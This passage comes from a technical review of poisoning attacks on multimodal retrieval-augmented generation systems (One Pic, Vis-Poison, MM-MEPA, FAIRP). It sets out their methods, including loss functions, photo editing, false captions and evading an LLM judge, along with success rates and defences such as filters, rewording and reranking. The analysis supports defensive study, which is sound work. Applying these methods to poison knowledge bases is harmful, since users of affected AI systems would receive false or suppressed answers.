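To get past the judge, the attacker adds a third loss that rewards a favourable verdict. When the attacker optimised against the judge in use, acceptance rose to between 79% and 100% on every check. Optimising against a different judge gave almost no benefit, so the attacker needs the judge's parameters as well as those of the retriever and the generator.

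The wording that Shereen and colleagues print for the third check contains the question and the answer but no image, so changing pixels could affect the judge only by changing the answer. Yet with Qwen as the judge, acceptance of the universal attack's answers rose from 1% to 100%. Either the judge did receive the image, or the generator was no longer giving the plain refusal. The judge's scores alone don't show which happened. In the second case, the attacker would have given up some control over the reply to gain the judge's approval.

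Rewording the question before the search had little effect on most attacks, even though the attacker had optimised the page for the original wording. The exception was the single-question attack on ColPali, where the share of planted pages ranking first fell from 60% to 20%, probably from three of the five starting pages to one. ColPali compares individual tokens, so replacing a few words may remove the matches that the page was optimised to produce.

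Because the attacker plants only one page, Shereen and colleagues expect a majority vote over the retrieved pages to expose it easily, though voting would slow answers and might lower accuracy on ordinary questions. But for questions like those in the AI set, only one page in the knowledge base contains the answer. Five retrieved pages might then produce one correct answer, one planted answer and three replies that the answer isn't on the page. Those three replies would outvote a planted refusal, but a targeted false answer would tie with the correct one.

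## Changing what the picture shows (Vis-Poison)

Shereen and colleagues optimise a page's pixels both to win retrieval and to change the answer, which requires gradients from both models. Vis-Poison, published by Liang and colleagues in the Findings of EMNLP 2026, needs no access to either model. The attacker starts with a photograph that answers the question and visibly changes the one detail that determines the answer.

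In one Vis-Poison example, a user asks what colour the downspouts are on the side of the Bull & Stirrup pub in Chester. The attacker takes a photograph of the pub and changes only the downspouts, from red to black. The picture still shows the right pub, so a search for the pub should still find it, but a generator that takes the colour from the picture will answer black.

An attacker could also generate the picture from scratch, as in MM-PoisonRAG. Liang and colleagues object that an image generator asked for a blue-chinned sapphire, a species of hummingbird, may produce a generic blue bird without the traits that identify the species. Editing a real photograph keeps those traits.

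The attacker has to know roughly what the user will ask and find a picture that answers it. The attack is otherwise black-box, with no access to the retriever, the generator or the captioning model, and the attacker controls no text. The attacker plants one image for each target question.

### Planner, editor and verifier

Three models build the image. The planner, a vision-language model, receives the question, the false answer and the photograph, and describes the smallest edit that would make the false answer true. The edit may change text already in the scene, such as a shop sign, but may not add a caption or overlay. An image-editing model then makes the change. The verifier, another vision-language model, checks whether the new picture positively supports the false answer. If it doesn't, the planner receives the verifier's explanation and the process repeats.

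Liang and colleagues used Gemma 4-31B as planner and verifier and FLUX.2 [klein] 9B as editor, all on one consumer graphics card. From 6,046 suitable WebQA questions, a single round produced 4,416 images that the verifier accepted (73%). In a test with 180 questions, replacing the planner's instructions with a fixed template lowered the acceptance rate from 74.4% to 58.3%.

All the main success rates cover accepted images only. This is fair from the attacker's side, since an attacker who builds images offline has no reason to plant rejected ones, but it overstates how many questions are open to attack. In the 180-question test, GPT-5.4 gave the false answer for 73.9% of the 134 accepted images but for 60.0% of all 180. The 46 rejected images therefore worked about nine times, or 20%. Further rounds would presumably fix some of them, but Liang and colleagues ran only one.

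The verifier isn't perfect either. On 100 images, its agreement with human annotators had a Cohen's kappa of 0.73, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Some accepted pictures probably don't show the false answer clearly, and these would tend to count later as failures to steer the generator.

### Why a caption can miss the edit

In caption-based search, the captioning model summarizes each image before anyone asks a question. Its summary of the pub image would probably mention the building and the street but not the downspouts. When the user's question later mentions the downspouts, the generator looks for them in the image.

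Liang and colleagues illustrate this with attention maps from a small model, Qwen3-VL-4B. When the model captions a photograph of a rooster, its attention spreads over the whole picture. When it has to say how many toes a rooster has, its attention moves to the foot. This is only one photograph, but other researchers have measured the same gap more systematically. Li and Zhang (2026) found in *GEASS* that the smaller an object is in a COCO photograph, the more often a generated description leaves it out. In *CaptionQA*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025) had a text-only model answer about 50 questions per image from a caption alone. Even with captions by strong proprietary models, scores were 9.2% to 16.4% lower than when models answered from the images.

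The omission mainly helps the attacker conceal the falsehood. A caption that mentioned black downspouts would help retrieval by matching a question about downspouts more closely, but it would also put the falsehood into text, where a fact-checker could find it.

A smaller edit is more likely to be left out of the caption, but it is also less likely to change the generator's answer. *Believing Is Seeing* (Vankadaru and DuTell, 2026) tested four models on pictures in which one object differs from what a model would predict. Shrinking that object to half its size made all four models lean less towards the answer in the picture.

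### Caption search and direct image search

Liang and colleagues tested 1,260 of the accepted images, 140 for each of nine kinds of edit. Half the questions were "easy" (two open models had both answered them correctly without a picture) and half were "hard" (both models had failed). The researchers planted the images in knowledge bases of 1,000, 10,000 or 30,000 photographs from COCO or Flickr30k, two collections of everyday scenes.

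The caption-based systems compared the question with captions from one of nine models, always using OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large. The shared-embedding systems compared the question directly with the image, using CLIP, SigLIP or Qwen3-VL-Embedding-2B. In both designs the generator received only the top-ranked image, so the planted image had to come first. This is how often it did on COCO, for the best and worst component of each design:

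| Search | 1,000 images | 10,000 images | 30,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Captions by Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92.8% | 85.2% | 79.8% |
| Captions by Llama 4 Scout | 81.1% | 65.1% | 57.2% |
| Direct, Qwen3-VL-Embedding-2B | 94.60% | 88.57% | 84.05% |
| Direct, CLIP | 88.65% | 74.60% | 66.75% |

CLIP was the easiest retriever to attack in One Pic but is the hardest in Vis-Poison. A pixel attack exploits weaknesses in how a retriever represents images, whereas Vis-Poison's edited photograph really is a picture of the pub, so a better retriever is more likely to find it. Better captions probably help the attack too, since a captioner that names the building makes the planted image easier to find, along with the unedited ones. An operator can't expect to fix this problem by switching to a better retriever.

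The knowledge bases may make the planted image easier to retrieve than it would be in practice. They hold everyday photographs, few of which compete with the planted image when the question is about one pub in Chester. A store built to answer such questions could well hold several genuine pictures of the pub, perhaps including the one the attacker edited. That picture and its edited copy would have nearly the same score, and if the order between them were random, the planted image would come first only about half as often as it does now.

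### Does easy retrieval make steering harder?

On the 30,000-image knowledge bases, end-to-end success ranged from 40.16% to 65.40% across the six generators and both kinds of search. Both extremes came from caption search, the lowest with Qwen3.6-Plus on COCO and the highest with Kimi-K2.6 on Flickr30k. Most of the spread comes from retrieval, since steering success ranged only from 68.1% to 73.1%.

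The product rule came close to the reported figure for caption search with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as generator. With the best direct retriever on COCO, it gives

$$0.8405 \times 0.695 \approx 0.584,$$

and the reported end-to-end figure is 58.97%. For each of the other five generators, the product is also within about 0.6 points of the reported maximum.

Winning retrieval and changing the answer were close to independent, based on case counts converted from the percentages. The retriever ranked the planted image first for 1,059 of the 1,260 questions, and the attack succeeded on 743 of those (70%). When Claude received the planted image directly for all 1,260 questions, it gave the false answer 876 times. The attack therefore succeeded with 133 of the 201 images that the retriever did not rank first (66%). The standard error of the difference is nearly four percentage points, so the gap could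 easily be chance.

Across questions, there is no sign that the images easiest to retrieve are the least effective at steering the generator to the false answer. The two goals could still conflict within a single question. If a bolder edit to each photograph made the generator more likely to give the false answer but the retriever less likely to find the picture, the attacker would face a trade-off every time, even if retrieval and steering were independent across the 1,260 cases. Detecting that trade-off would require editing the same photographs at several strengths and measuring both rates, which Liang and colleagues didn't do. The sample also can't show one kind of conflict, because the verifier excluded edits too restrained to show the false answer.

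The paper's evidence that the edit preserves retrieval is indirect. In a sample of 180 pairs, the cosine distance between the original and the edited version was below 0.2 for 98.9% of image embeddings and 88.3% of caption embeddings. These distances are small, but the score gaps between competing images can be much smaller. Two unit vectors at a distance of 0.2 differ by a vector of length $\sqrt{2 \times 0.2} \approx 0.63$, so the score against a question could in principle change by up to 0.63. A direct test would measure how often the unedited photographs rank first. Without it, we can't tell how many of the 201 misses were caused by the edit and how many by a question that already matched its photograph poorly.

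### Overriding what the generator knows

A poisoned image might succeed only because the generator has no idea of the answer. To separate this case from the more worrying one, Liang and colleagues first put each question to the generator without any image. They then counted how often the planted image $I^p$ produced the false answer $a^*$ among the questions the generator had answered correctly. With $a$ for the correct answer and $G(q, \varnothing)$ for the reply without an image, this override rate is

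$$P\big(G(q, \{I^p\}) = a^* \,\big|\, G(q, \varnothing) = a\big).$$

On questions the generators answered correctly without an image, steering success averaged 62.4%, ranging from 59.6% for Llama 4 Maverick to 65.1% for Kimi-K2.6. These made up 49.3% of the questions, and overall steering success averaged 69.8%, so the rate on the questions they had got wrong must have been about 77%. Knowing the answer lowered the success rate by around 15 points, but the attack still succeeded on most of the questions the generators could answer without an image.

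A correct answer to some of these questions may not mean the model knew it. One question asks whether a coin has an odd or even number of stars, and a model that guesses will be right half the time. The generator's prompt also tells it to answer from the retrieved image, so a model that reports black downspouts is partly following instructions. A prompt that invited it to question the image might give a lower rate.

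However, the prompt is probably not the only cause. In *Vision-Default, Prior-Override*, Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues (2026) showed pictures of recoloured objects, such as a blue strawberry, to five small open models and asked what colour the object *usually* is. Accuracy fell from over 90% with normally coloured pictures to between 17.7% and 55.7% with recoloured ones, even though the questions asked for stored knowledge and the picture was irrelevant. Earlier, in *When Seeing Overrides Knowing*, Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2025) had two open models complete sentences such as "The wolf is howling at the" next to a picture of a wolf howling at the sun. The models favoured the common-sense ending in only about a quarter of cases.

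Models don't always follow an image that conflicts with what they expect. Vankadaru and DuTell found that they are more likely to do so when the image is clear and when their expectation is weak, although these two factors explained only 3% to 10% of the variation between cases. Vis-Poison shows the same tendency, with an average steering success of 63.3% on easy questions and 76.4% on hard ones.

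On the hard questions, the edited photograph was slightly more persuasive than the genuine one, which led to the correct answer only 73.7% of the time, compared with 93.4% on the easy questions. A likely reason is that hard questions often have surprising answers. If a model would otherwise answer that a pub's drainpipes are black, the genuine photograph contradicts that answer and the edited one supports it.

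### Which details can be changed

The kind of edit mattered more than the choice of generator. The examples below come from Liang and colleagues, and the rates are averages over the six generators when each received the planted image.

| Edit | Example | Steering success |
|---|---|---|
| Colour | A pub's red downspouts become black | 86.9% |
| Replacement | Rembrandt holds a sword instead of a book | 83.0% |
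| Sign | "Tropical Isle" becomes "Bourbon Street" | 78.6% |
| Surface | The spiral on a mantis's back becomes a star | 76.3% |
| Person | One more Olympic medallist has facial hair | 74.0% |
| Shape | A bird's tail becomes shorter than its body | 59.2% |
| Scene | Light falls on an arch from above instead of from its base | 58.7% |
| Count | A coin has an even number of stars instead of an odd one | 58.0% |
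| Layout | A station clock moves from the centre to the far left | 53.9% |

Liang and colleagues gave each type of edit equal weight, which produces an average rate of 69.8%. Weighting the types by their share of all 4,416 accepted images raises the average to about 73%. Colour edits were the most common type in that set, and layout edits were among the rarest.

They suggest that layout, count, scene and shape edits do worse because the generator has to reason precisely about space, number or structure. For counts, there is good evidence of another cause, which is that models often don't count at all. In *CounterCount*, Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues (2026) gave 16 models pairs of pictures that differed in the number of a familiar part, such as a rabbit with two ears and one with four. The models' accuracy was 91.6% on the normal pictures and 49.5% on the altered ones, where people scored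 97.5%. In 77% of their errors on the altered pictures, the models gave the usual number. The models included GPT-5.6 Luna and Sonnet 5, so newer systems have this fault too.

Models from 2025 did even worse. *Vision Language Models are Biased* (Vo, Dang and colleagues, 2025) tested five of them on altered versions of famous things, such as an Adidas logo with a fourth stripe, and measured an average accuracy of 17.05%. Vis-Poison's 58.0% for count edits is high by comparison. Its subjects are mostly less famous, so the models have weaker expectations about how they should look. The verifier is also a vision-language model and presumably relies on such expectations too, so it would have rejected many of the count edits that other models miss.

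These results are consistent with the blue strawberries. The model reports a colour because it is obvious at a glance, but a count takes closer inspection, and a model that recognises the subject often gives the usual number without counting. An attacker can therefore find a fact easy to change in a photograph but still hard to change in the model's answer.

Editing a photograph cannot change many facts, such as the year the pub was built, because the photograph does not show them. Ju and colleagues make this criticism of semantic editing in general. WebQA's image questions suit the attack because they are mostly about visible details.

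### Filters and extra images

Liang and colleagues ran 180 of the planted images through an image filter and a text filter. The image filter, a forgery detector called TruFor, blocked 3.89% of them at its default threshold of 0.5, and the average score was 0.11. The text filter screened captions written by GPT-5.4 for attempts to manipulate the model, then used Qwen3.6-Plus to check the captions' claims on the web. It blocked 22.78% of the images.

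The Vis-Poison paper also tested earlier attacks on the same questions against the text filter. The filter blocked every PoisonedEye entry, because that attack's text contains an instruction to the model, and it frequently blocked PoisonedRAG and MM-PoisonRAG, whose texts state the falsehood outright. This ranking is to be expected from a filter that reads only text, since Vis-Poison's falsehood is in the picture and often doesn't appear in the caption.

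The 22.78% is hard to interpret without the rejection rate for genuine captions. If the filter also rejected one genuine caption in five, it could barely tell poisoned captions from genuine ones. But the fact-checker accepts any claim unless it finds clear evidence against it, and few web pages discuss the colour of a pub's drainpipes. A checker that compared the picture with other photographs of the same pub would have a better chance of catching the attack, but Liang and colleagues didn't test one.

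The last defence gives the generator three images instead of one. In 180 COCO cases where the planted image had ranked first, adding the two images ranked below it reduced average steering success from 70.6% to 63.1%. The drop was smallest for Qwen3.5-397B-A17B (3.3 points) and largest for Llama 4 Maverick (11.1 points).

The two extra images came from a collection of everyday photographs, so they were rarely relevant to the question. The test therefore measures how much irrelevant pictures distract the generator, and gives little evidence of what would happen if one of them showed the same pub with red pipes.

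Retrieving three images also gives the planted image more chances to be included. The best direct retriever ranks it first 84.05% of the time, so one-image retrieval gives an end-to-end rate of about 0.8405 × 70.6% ≈ 59.3%. If steering stayed at 63.1% wherever the planted image ranked, the planted image would have to reach the top three for more than 94% of questions for three-image retrieval to help the attacker. With a lower top-three rate, retrieving three images would reduce the attack's success.

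## Controlling only the image or only the metadata (FAIRP and MM-MEPA)

Vis-Poison's attacker must be able to add pictures, but on many sites outsiders can edit only the text around them. In March 2026, Edemacu and Shokri described MM-MEPA, which rewrites an image's metadata without changing the image. FAIRP, which Ju and colleagues published in November 2026, covers the opposite case, where the attacker submits an image and the knowledge base generates the caption.

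An attacker who controls only the metadata can still state a falsehood in it. FAIRP's attacker controls only the image, so they have no text in which to state one and instead push useful evidence out of the model's context.

### Rewriting the metadata of an untouched image

MM-MEPA is suited to attacking online shops, news archives and scientific collections where staff control the pictures but other people can write captions, tags or alt-text. In one example, a user asks what style of earrings the singer P. Susheela is wearing. The attacker has planted a caption that describes them as studs, and the system repeats this in its answer.

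The caption has to resemble the question, or the search won't rank the entry high enough. It also has to stay close to the picture, in case the operator checks that image and text agree. The attacker therefore looks for the text $t$ that solves

$$\max_t\ \langle e_q,\, f_T(t)\rangle \quad \text{subject to} \quad \langle e_{\text{img}},\, f_T(t)\rangle \ge \tau,$$

where $e_q$ and $e_{\text{img}}$ are the embeddings of the question and the picture, $f_T$ is the text encoder, and $\tau$ is the lowest acceptable similarity between caption and picture.

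The false answer is introduced when GPT-4.1 mini writes the candidate captions, and is not part of this objective. The model receives the question, the correct answer and a description of the picture, and writes several neutral-sounding captions that each give a plausible wrong answer once. The attacker embeds the captions, discards any that fall below $\tau$, and keeps the one closest to the question.

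Suppose caption A scores 0.80 against the question and 0.15 against the picture, B scores 0.74 and 0.27, and C scores 0.68 and 0.31. With $\tau = 0.2$, A falls below the cutoff and B wins. Edemacu and Shokri also give a version without a cutoff, which maximises $\langle e_q + \lambda e_{\text{img}}, f_T(t)\rangle$, where $\lambda$ sets how much similarity to the picture counts. In this example, A wins at $\lambda = 0$, B at $\lambda = 1$ and C at $\lambda = 2$.

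PoisonedRAG and Poisoned-MRAG revise their false text until a language model gives the target answer. MM-MEPA has no such step, so it meets the generation condition only if the generator bases its answer on a plainly stated claim in a caption.

### How often the false captions worked

The tests used 230 questions from MultimodalQA, with one entry retrieved per question, and 2,511 from WebQA, with two. For each question, the attacker planted one entry that paired the genuine picture with a false caption. The genuine and planted entries therefore have the same image term in the retrieval score, so only their captions can make one rank above the other.

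The results for a fourth retriever, FLAVA, resemble those for CLIP. All figures are percentages:

| Benchmark | Retriever | Genuine evidence retrieved before the attack | Planted caption retrieved | BLIP-2 accuracy, before and after | Success, BLIP-2 | Success, LLaVA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultimodalQA | CLIP | 96.5 | 40.4 | 44.8, 31.3 | 50.0 | 40.1 |
| MultimodalQA | OpenCLIP | 97.8 | 43.5 | 44.8, 29.1 | 53.0 | 40.1 |
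| MultimodalQA | SigLIP | 15.2 | 86.5 | 29.1, 7.4 | 91.6 | 73.3 |
| WebQA | CLIP | 66.1 | 89.1 | 36.0, 5.8 | 64.5 | 52.4 |
| WebQA | OpenCLIP | 78.5 | 94.1 | 34.5, 4.5 | 66.7 | 54.7 |
| WebQA | SigLIP | 15.7 | 11.4 | 32.4, 28.1 | 25.4 | 24.2 |

The paper's headline figure of over 91% comes from SigLIP on MultimodalQA. Before the attack, that retriever found the right evidence for only 15.2% of questions, so an operator who tested it would be unlikely to use it. The CLIP and OpenCLIP results on the same benchmark, between 40% and 53%, are a better guide to how the attack would perform in practice.

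Even those rates are somewhat too high. With CLIP and BLIP-2, the attack was counted as successful on 50.0% of questions, but the search retrieved the planted caption for only 40.4%. The success rates on MultimodalQA fit whole numbers out of 202 questions, while the retrieval rates fit whole numbers out of the full 230. If those are the denominators, there were 101 successes but only 93 retrievals. Because the context held only one entry, at least eight of the successful answers can't have come from the planted caption.

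The scoring rule probably explains them, because it counts a success whenever the generator's answer appears anywhere in the planted caption. That caption describes the same picture in about a sentence, so a short answer can match one of its words by accident.

The results on WebQA are more convincing because they show that the false caption can change the answer even when genuine evidence is retrieved with it. With CLIP, the share of questions for which the search found genuine evidence fell 13 points, from 66.1% to 52.8%, while BLIP-2's accuracy fell 30 points. Even if every lost retrieval had turned a correct answer into a wrong one, that would explain less than half of the drop in accuracy. The obvious explanation for the rest is that the generator relied on the false caption.

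Ha and colleagues had a much lower success rate, 4.8%, with false captions on true images, but their search ignored captions. Edemacu and Shokri used the text in both the search and the generator's context. Their two generators, BLIP-2 and LLaVA, also date from 2023, and a newer model might rely more on the image.

Rewording the questions made little difference. With CLIP and BLIP-2, success fell from 50.0% to 48.5% on MultimodalQA and from 64.5% to 60.3% on WebQA. Checking whether image and caption agree didn't help either. The attack selects captions for their similarity to the picture, so genuine and planted captions had almost the same range of scores. The paper also sets the detection threshold at only 0.2, while an unrelated text and picture score about 0.15 by the CLIP averages given earlier. The check therefore rejects captions about something else entirely, but replacing "hoops"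 with "studs" barely changes the score.

### A poisoned image with a true caption

In the system that FAIRP attacks, the user submits a photograph with a question, and the search compares fused image-text embeddings. The system automatically writes a caption of 75 to 110 words describing what is visible in each new upload. The attacker starts with pictures unrelated to the question and changes their pixels until the search ranks them above the genuine entries. A picture of traffic cones might then be retrieved for a question about a grapevine, with a caption that correctly describes traffic cones.

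Such an entry contains nothing false for a fact-checker to find, and its image and caption agree, but it is useless for answering the question.

Ju and colleagues build the image by minimising three losses together:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_r + 0.1\,\mathcal{L}_c + 0.1\,\mathcal{L}_s.$$

The retrieval loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_r = \max\big(0,\; b^* + \kappa - s\big), \qquad s = \cos\big(\mathbf{q}^*,\, f_I(x)\big).$$

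Here $x$ is the poisoned image and $\mathbf{q}^*$ is the fused embedding of the photograph and question, or the centre of a category of queries. $b^*$ is the highest score of any genuine entry for the query (for a category, the average of these highest scores). The margin $\kappa$ is 0.3.

The margin is there because the attacker optimises the image alone, while the search will score the image together with a caption about traffic cones. Suppose the best genuine entry scores 0.80, the caption's similarity to the query is 0.45, and its similarity to the poisoned image is 0.40. If the attacker stops when the image reaches 0.85, just ahead of the genuine entry, the fused score is

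$$\frac{0.85 + 0.45}{\sqrt{2 + 2 \times 0.40}} \approx 0.78,$$

and the poisoned entry loses. If the image reaches 0.95, the fused score is about 0.84 and it wins.

In this example the loss requires a similarity of 1.10, but a cosine cannot exceed 1. The target is unreachable whenever the best genuine entry scores above 0.7, so the retrieval loss never falls to zero and competes with the other two losses for all 500 optimisation steps. The attacker should therefore need only a rough guess at $b^*$, although in principle the formula requires the top score from the clean knowledge base.

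### Keeping the caption

An image pushed towards a different subject may also get a different caption. In one example, the captioner described a picture of a cyclist doing a trick as animals on a race track after the attack had altered it. A reviewer would notice that at once. The caption-preservation loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_c = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \log p_C\big(t^0_j \mid t^0_{<j},\, x\big),$$

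where $t^0$ is the caption of the original image, with $n$ tokens, and $p_C$ is the probability that the captioning model assigns to each token given the poisoned image and the tokens before it. The loss is low when the model would still write the original caption. With it, the cyclist stayed a cyclist.

The visual regulariser $\mathcal{L}_s$ has two terms that keep the image looking natural. LPIPS uses a neural network to estimate how different two images look to a person, and the other term penalises abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels in the perturbation. FAIRP has no fixed perturbation budget. Its reported image quality (a peak signal-to-noise ratio of 31 dB) corresponds to a typical change in pixel value of about 7 on the 0 to 255 scale, though single pixels may change far more.

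Keeping the caption should be hardest when one model does both the searching and the captioning, since any change to its view of the image affects both. Ju and colleagues tested this with BLIP and CoCa, two models that can do both jobs:

| Model | Caption-preservation loss | Caption unchanged | Success by text matching | Success by language-model judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP | No | 1.8% | 49.4% | 54.8% |
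| BLIP | Yes | 73.2% | 43.2% | 52.6% |
| CoCa | No | 0.4% | 49.3% | 56.3% |
| CoCa | Yes | 79.4% | 52.0% | 58.1% |

Preserving the captions reduces the attack's success little or not at all. However, the 1.8% exaggerates the original problem because a caption counts as unchanged only if every character is the same, so even swapping "street" for "road" would count as a change. In the main experiments, where the captioner was a separate model, 67.5% of captions survived without the loss term and 89.8% with it.

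To explain why the two goals are compatible, Ju and colleagues blurred 1,000 images one small square at a time, at 169 positions per image, and recorded how much each blur changed the retrieval score and the probability of the caption. On average, 30.9% of the 34 positions that mattered most for retrieval were also among the 34 that mattered most for captioning, somewhat more than the 20.1% expected by chance. Most of the sensitive positions therefore differed between the two tasks.

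This is indirect evidence for the explanation because the test blurred users' photographs, while the attack alters pictures in the knowledge base. Two tasks can also depend on the same region but respond to different changes in it. The retention figures are stronger evidence that an attacker can move the embedding while keeping the caption.

### Success without a target answer

FAIRP names no false answer, so it needs less from the generator. In place of the generation condition $G(q, C) = a^*$, it requires only

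$$G(q, C) \ne a,$$

where $a$ is the correct answer. In one of the paper's examples, the system should have answered *Vitis labrusca*, a species of grape, and replied "Unknown" after the attack. In another, it changed "Brazil" to "USA". Both count as successes.

The choice of questions makes the condition even easier to meet. Ju and colleagues count success only on questions that the generator answered wrongly without retrieval and correctly with clean retrieval. An attack that removes the evidence therefore succeeds if the generator answers wrongly again.

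This is a sensible way to measure displacement, because a question that the generator can answer from memory, or can't answer even with the evidence, is uninformative. But it leaves few questions, on average about 140 out of 1,000. The experiments combined three retrievers (UniIR, SigLIP and CLIP) with four generators, and scored every answer both by text matching and by a language-model judge. The smallest group, Qwen2.5-VL with CLIP, had 35 questions.

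For fixed questions, with three poisoned images aimed at each, the average success rate was 77.6%. In the paper's pooled counts, the attack changed the answers to about 111 of every 1,000 questions from right to wrong. Average accuracy was 17.4% without retrieval, 30.4% with clean retrieval and 17.2% after poisoning. The attack therefore cancelled the benefit of retrieval almost exactly, as expected if the generator then relies on what it learned in training. MM-MEPA's false captions, by contrast, lowered BLIP-2's accuracy far more than the loss of evidence could explain.

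A generator may also give no answer. *In RAG We Trust?* (2026) tested a text-only system instructed to answer only from its context, and found that irrelevant context stopped it from answering at all. FAIRP's generators had a looser instruction and could guess.

### Shared categories, and evidence that was no help

The category version used 75 images, three for each of 25 categories, to cover 740 questions. The average success rate was 51.6%, but accuracy over all questions fell only from about 37% to 33%. With SigLIP and Qwen2.5-VL, the language-model judge counted the attack as successful on 68 of 127 eligible questions (53.5%), while overall accuracy rose from 41.2% to 41.5%.

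Both can be true because the success rate counts only answers that went from right to wrong. In that configuration, about as many must have gone from wrong to right, so the category attack with this retriever changed which questions the system got wrong more than how many. Clean retrieval sometimes returns misleading entries, and an attack that displaces evidence removes those too.

The category attack did best with UniIR, at 66.9%. Its success with UniIR fell to 28.6% when the search compared only images, although image-only search had made the fixed-question attack stronger. The questions in the benchmark, InfoSeek, may explain the drop. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2023) built most of them from templates, with one or two wordings for each of 300 kinds of fact (*Can Pre-trained Vision and Language Models Answer Visual Information-Seeking Questions?*). Queries in a category can therefore have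 nearly the same question even when their photographs differ, and when the search combines image and text, a single image for the whole category can be made to match that shared question.

### Three images for three places

FAIRP's success rate rose from 22.8% with one poisoned image per question to 95.2% with three, which is the clearest evidence that it works by displacement. Ju and colleagues measured success by text matching, using SigLIP with image-only search. At least one poisoned image reached the context for every question, however many they planted.

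With one poisoned image, two genuine entries remain. The original three entries had enabled the generator to answer every eligible question, so the attack mainly works when the entry that dropped out was the one the generator needed. If exactly one of the three held the answer, and it was equally likely to be any of them, losing the lowest-ranked entry would remove the answer to a third of the questions. The actual figure is lower, probably because the best evidence tends to rank higher and because two entries sometimes hold the same fact.

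Retrieval success, defined as getting at least one poisoned entry into the context, was 100% in both cases and is therefore a poor guide to this attack. The attack's success depends on how many places in the context the poisoned entries take.

An attack that plants a falsehood depends less on filling the whole context. One Poisoned-MRAG pair beside two genuine ones still succeeded on 54% of InfoSeek questions, and MM-MEPA's single caption filled at most one of two places on WebQA. But attacks with false text can also rely on displacing correct documents. *When Safety Becomes a Vulnerability* (2026) describes a direct test for text-only RAG, which puts the correct documents back into the context beside the planted ones. PoisonedRAG, which inserts five documents, succeeded much less often in this test. FAIRP would presumably do even worse, since its entries contain nothing that contradicts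 the correct document.

An operator can make displacement harder by retrieving more entries. When the system retrieved five entries, FAIRP succeeded substantially more often once the attacker planted five images. When it retrieved only one, a single planted image was enough. With UniIR, that image ranked first for 98.1% of the fixed questions, and the attack succeeded on 98.0% or 80.5% of the eligible ones, depending on the judging method.

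Searching with several wordings of the question at once was a better defense than replacing the question with a single rewording. With a single rewording, 84.4% of the previously successful attacks still worked. Combining the rankings from the original question and three rewordings reduced average attack success from 77.6% to 60.1%. This may be because combining the rankings brings a genuine entry back into the context, which the one-image test suggests is often enough for the system to answer correctly.

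Ordinary image processing was a weak defence. Of 100 successful attacks, 93 survived JPEG compression, 95 a slight blur and 96 a small crop. Only 74 survived when the images were shrunk to 90% and enlarged again.

None of these systems had a reranker. A vision-language model used as one, checking each entry against the question, should easily reject traffic cones as evidence for a question about grapes, unless the attacker optimises against it too. The reranker could restore the genuine evidence only if the first search retrieved more entries than the attacker had planted. Ju and colleagues recommend checking entries against the question because checking that the image and caption agree gives no protection.

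### Other attacks without their text

Ju and colleagues adapted PoisonedEye, MM-PoisonRAG and Yang and colleagues' medical attack to a knowledge base that generates its own captions. Their average success rate fell to 2.3%.

The adapted attacks failed in two ways. When the attacker copied the query photograph or chose a related one, the search could retrieve it, but the system captioned it correctly and the generator could still answer, so the attack failed the generation condition. When the attacker optimised an unrelated picture together with a malicious text, the knowledge base replaced that text with its own caption. This moved the fused embedding away from the query, and the entry missed the top three, failing the retrieval condition. FAIRP includes a margin to allow for this shift.

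The low figure doesn't mean those attacks are weak in the systems they were designed for, where the attacker supplies the caption. Unaltered and randomly perturbed source images did even worse and never reached the top three, so FAIRP's results come from the optimisation.

Visual editing like Liang and colleagues' survives automatic captioning, but it works only for facts that a picture can show. Of the 1,000 fixed questions, 801 concern other facts, such as a building's construction year, an artwork's creator or the city a building is in. This share is high because InfoSeek's creators set rules against trivial questions about visual attributes. They estimated that 95.6% of the questions require knowledge beyond the picture. Visual editing would suit WebQA's image questions much better.

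For the 801 questions, FAIRP can stop the system from giving the right year but can't make it give a particular wrong one. An attacker with access to the metadata could write the wrong year in a caption.

### The weight on image and text

How much either attacker can achieve depends on how the search combines an entry's image and text. In *UniIR*, the source of one of FAIRP's retrievers, Wei, Chen and colleagues (2023) use training to set separate weights for the image and text in both the query and the entry. FAIRP's attacker controls the image's contribution to an entry's score, and MM-MEPA's attacker controls the text's. Giving the image less weight reduces the influence of FAIRP's attacker but increases that of MM-MEPA's, so no single setting protects against both.

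Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Closing the Modality Gap for Mixed Modality Search*, found that for a typed search for Mount Fuji, CLIP ranked the sentence "this is a great paper" above a picture of the mountain. Even with equal weights, the caption can therefore dominate the ranking for a typed question, which favours whoever writes the metadata.

The effect shows up when Ju and colleagues moved their finished images from InfoSeek to WebQA, where the questions are text only, without optimising them again. The ranges cover three retrievers and, for success, four generators:

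| Weight on the image | Poisoned image in the top three | Success |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 85.3–98.5% | 48.6–68.5% |
| 75% | 40.9–80.9% | 16.2–54.2% |
| 50% | 17.9–27.3% | 1.6–13.6% |

It may seem strange that images made for other questions on another benchmark should win at all. The modality gap offers an explanation. Each image was optimised towards the sum of a photograph's embedding and a question's embedding, which lies partly in the text region. With the CLIP averages used earlier, a point in that direction scores about

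$$\frac{0.15 + 0.51}{\sqrt{2 + 2 \times 0.15}} \approx 0.44$$

against an unrelated typed question, while a genuine matching picture gets only about 0.3. Once captions count equally, the genuine entry's caption matches the question and the poisoned entry's doesn't, and most of the advantage disappears. The images depend much more on the retriever than on the benchmark, and hardly ever work against a different one.

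On InfoSeek, success peaked at 95.0% when the image had 60% to 70% of the weight, and declined at 80%. A heavier image weight reduces the effect of the irrelevant caption. But the attacker had optimised the images for a query that mixed photograph and question equally. If the query's weights shift too, its embedding moves away from that target and towards the user's photograph, so genuine photographs of the same thing compete more strongly.

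Reducing the image weight suppresses FAIRP, but Ju and colleagues found that it also sharply reduces how often the search finds the right evidence. Li and colleagues propose a different change to CLIP-type retrievers, intended to improve search rather than security. They subtract the average image embedding from every image embedding and the average text embedding from every text embedding. This removes most of the gap between the two types of embedding and improved their ranking score by up to 26 points. It might also remove the poisoned images' advantage on typed questions, though an attacker who knew the averages could optimise new images against the corrected embeddings.

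## When the two goals conflict

Many of the attacks so far split the two goals between a picture and a text, so the goals have little chance to interfere with each other. In One Pic, the same pixels have to serve both goals, so a change that helps one may undo progress on the other.

Success rates alone don't show how often the two goals conflict, because an attack can win retrieval and fail to change the answer for other reasons. It is clearer to start with how one small change to the picture affects the loss for each goal.

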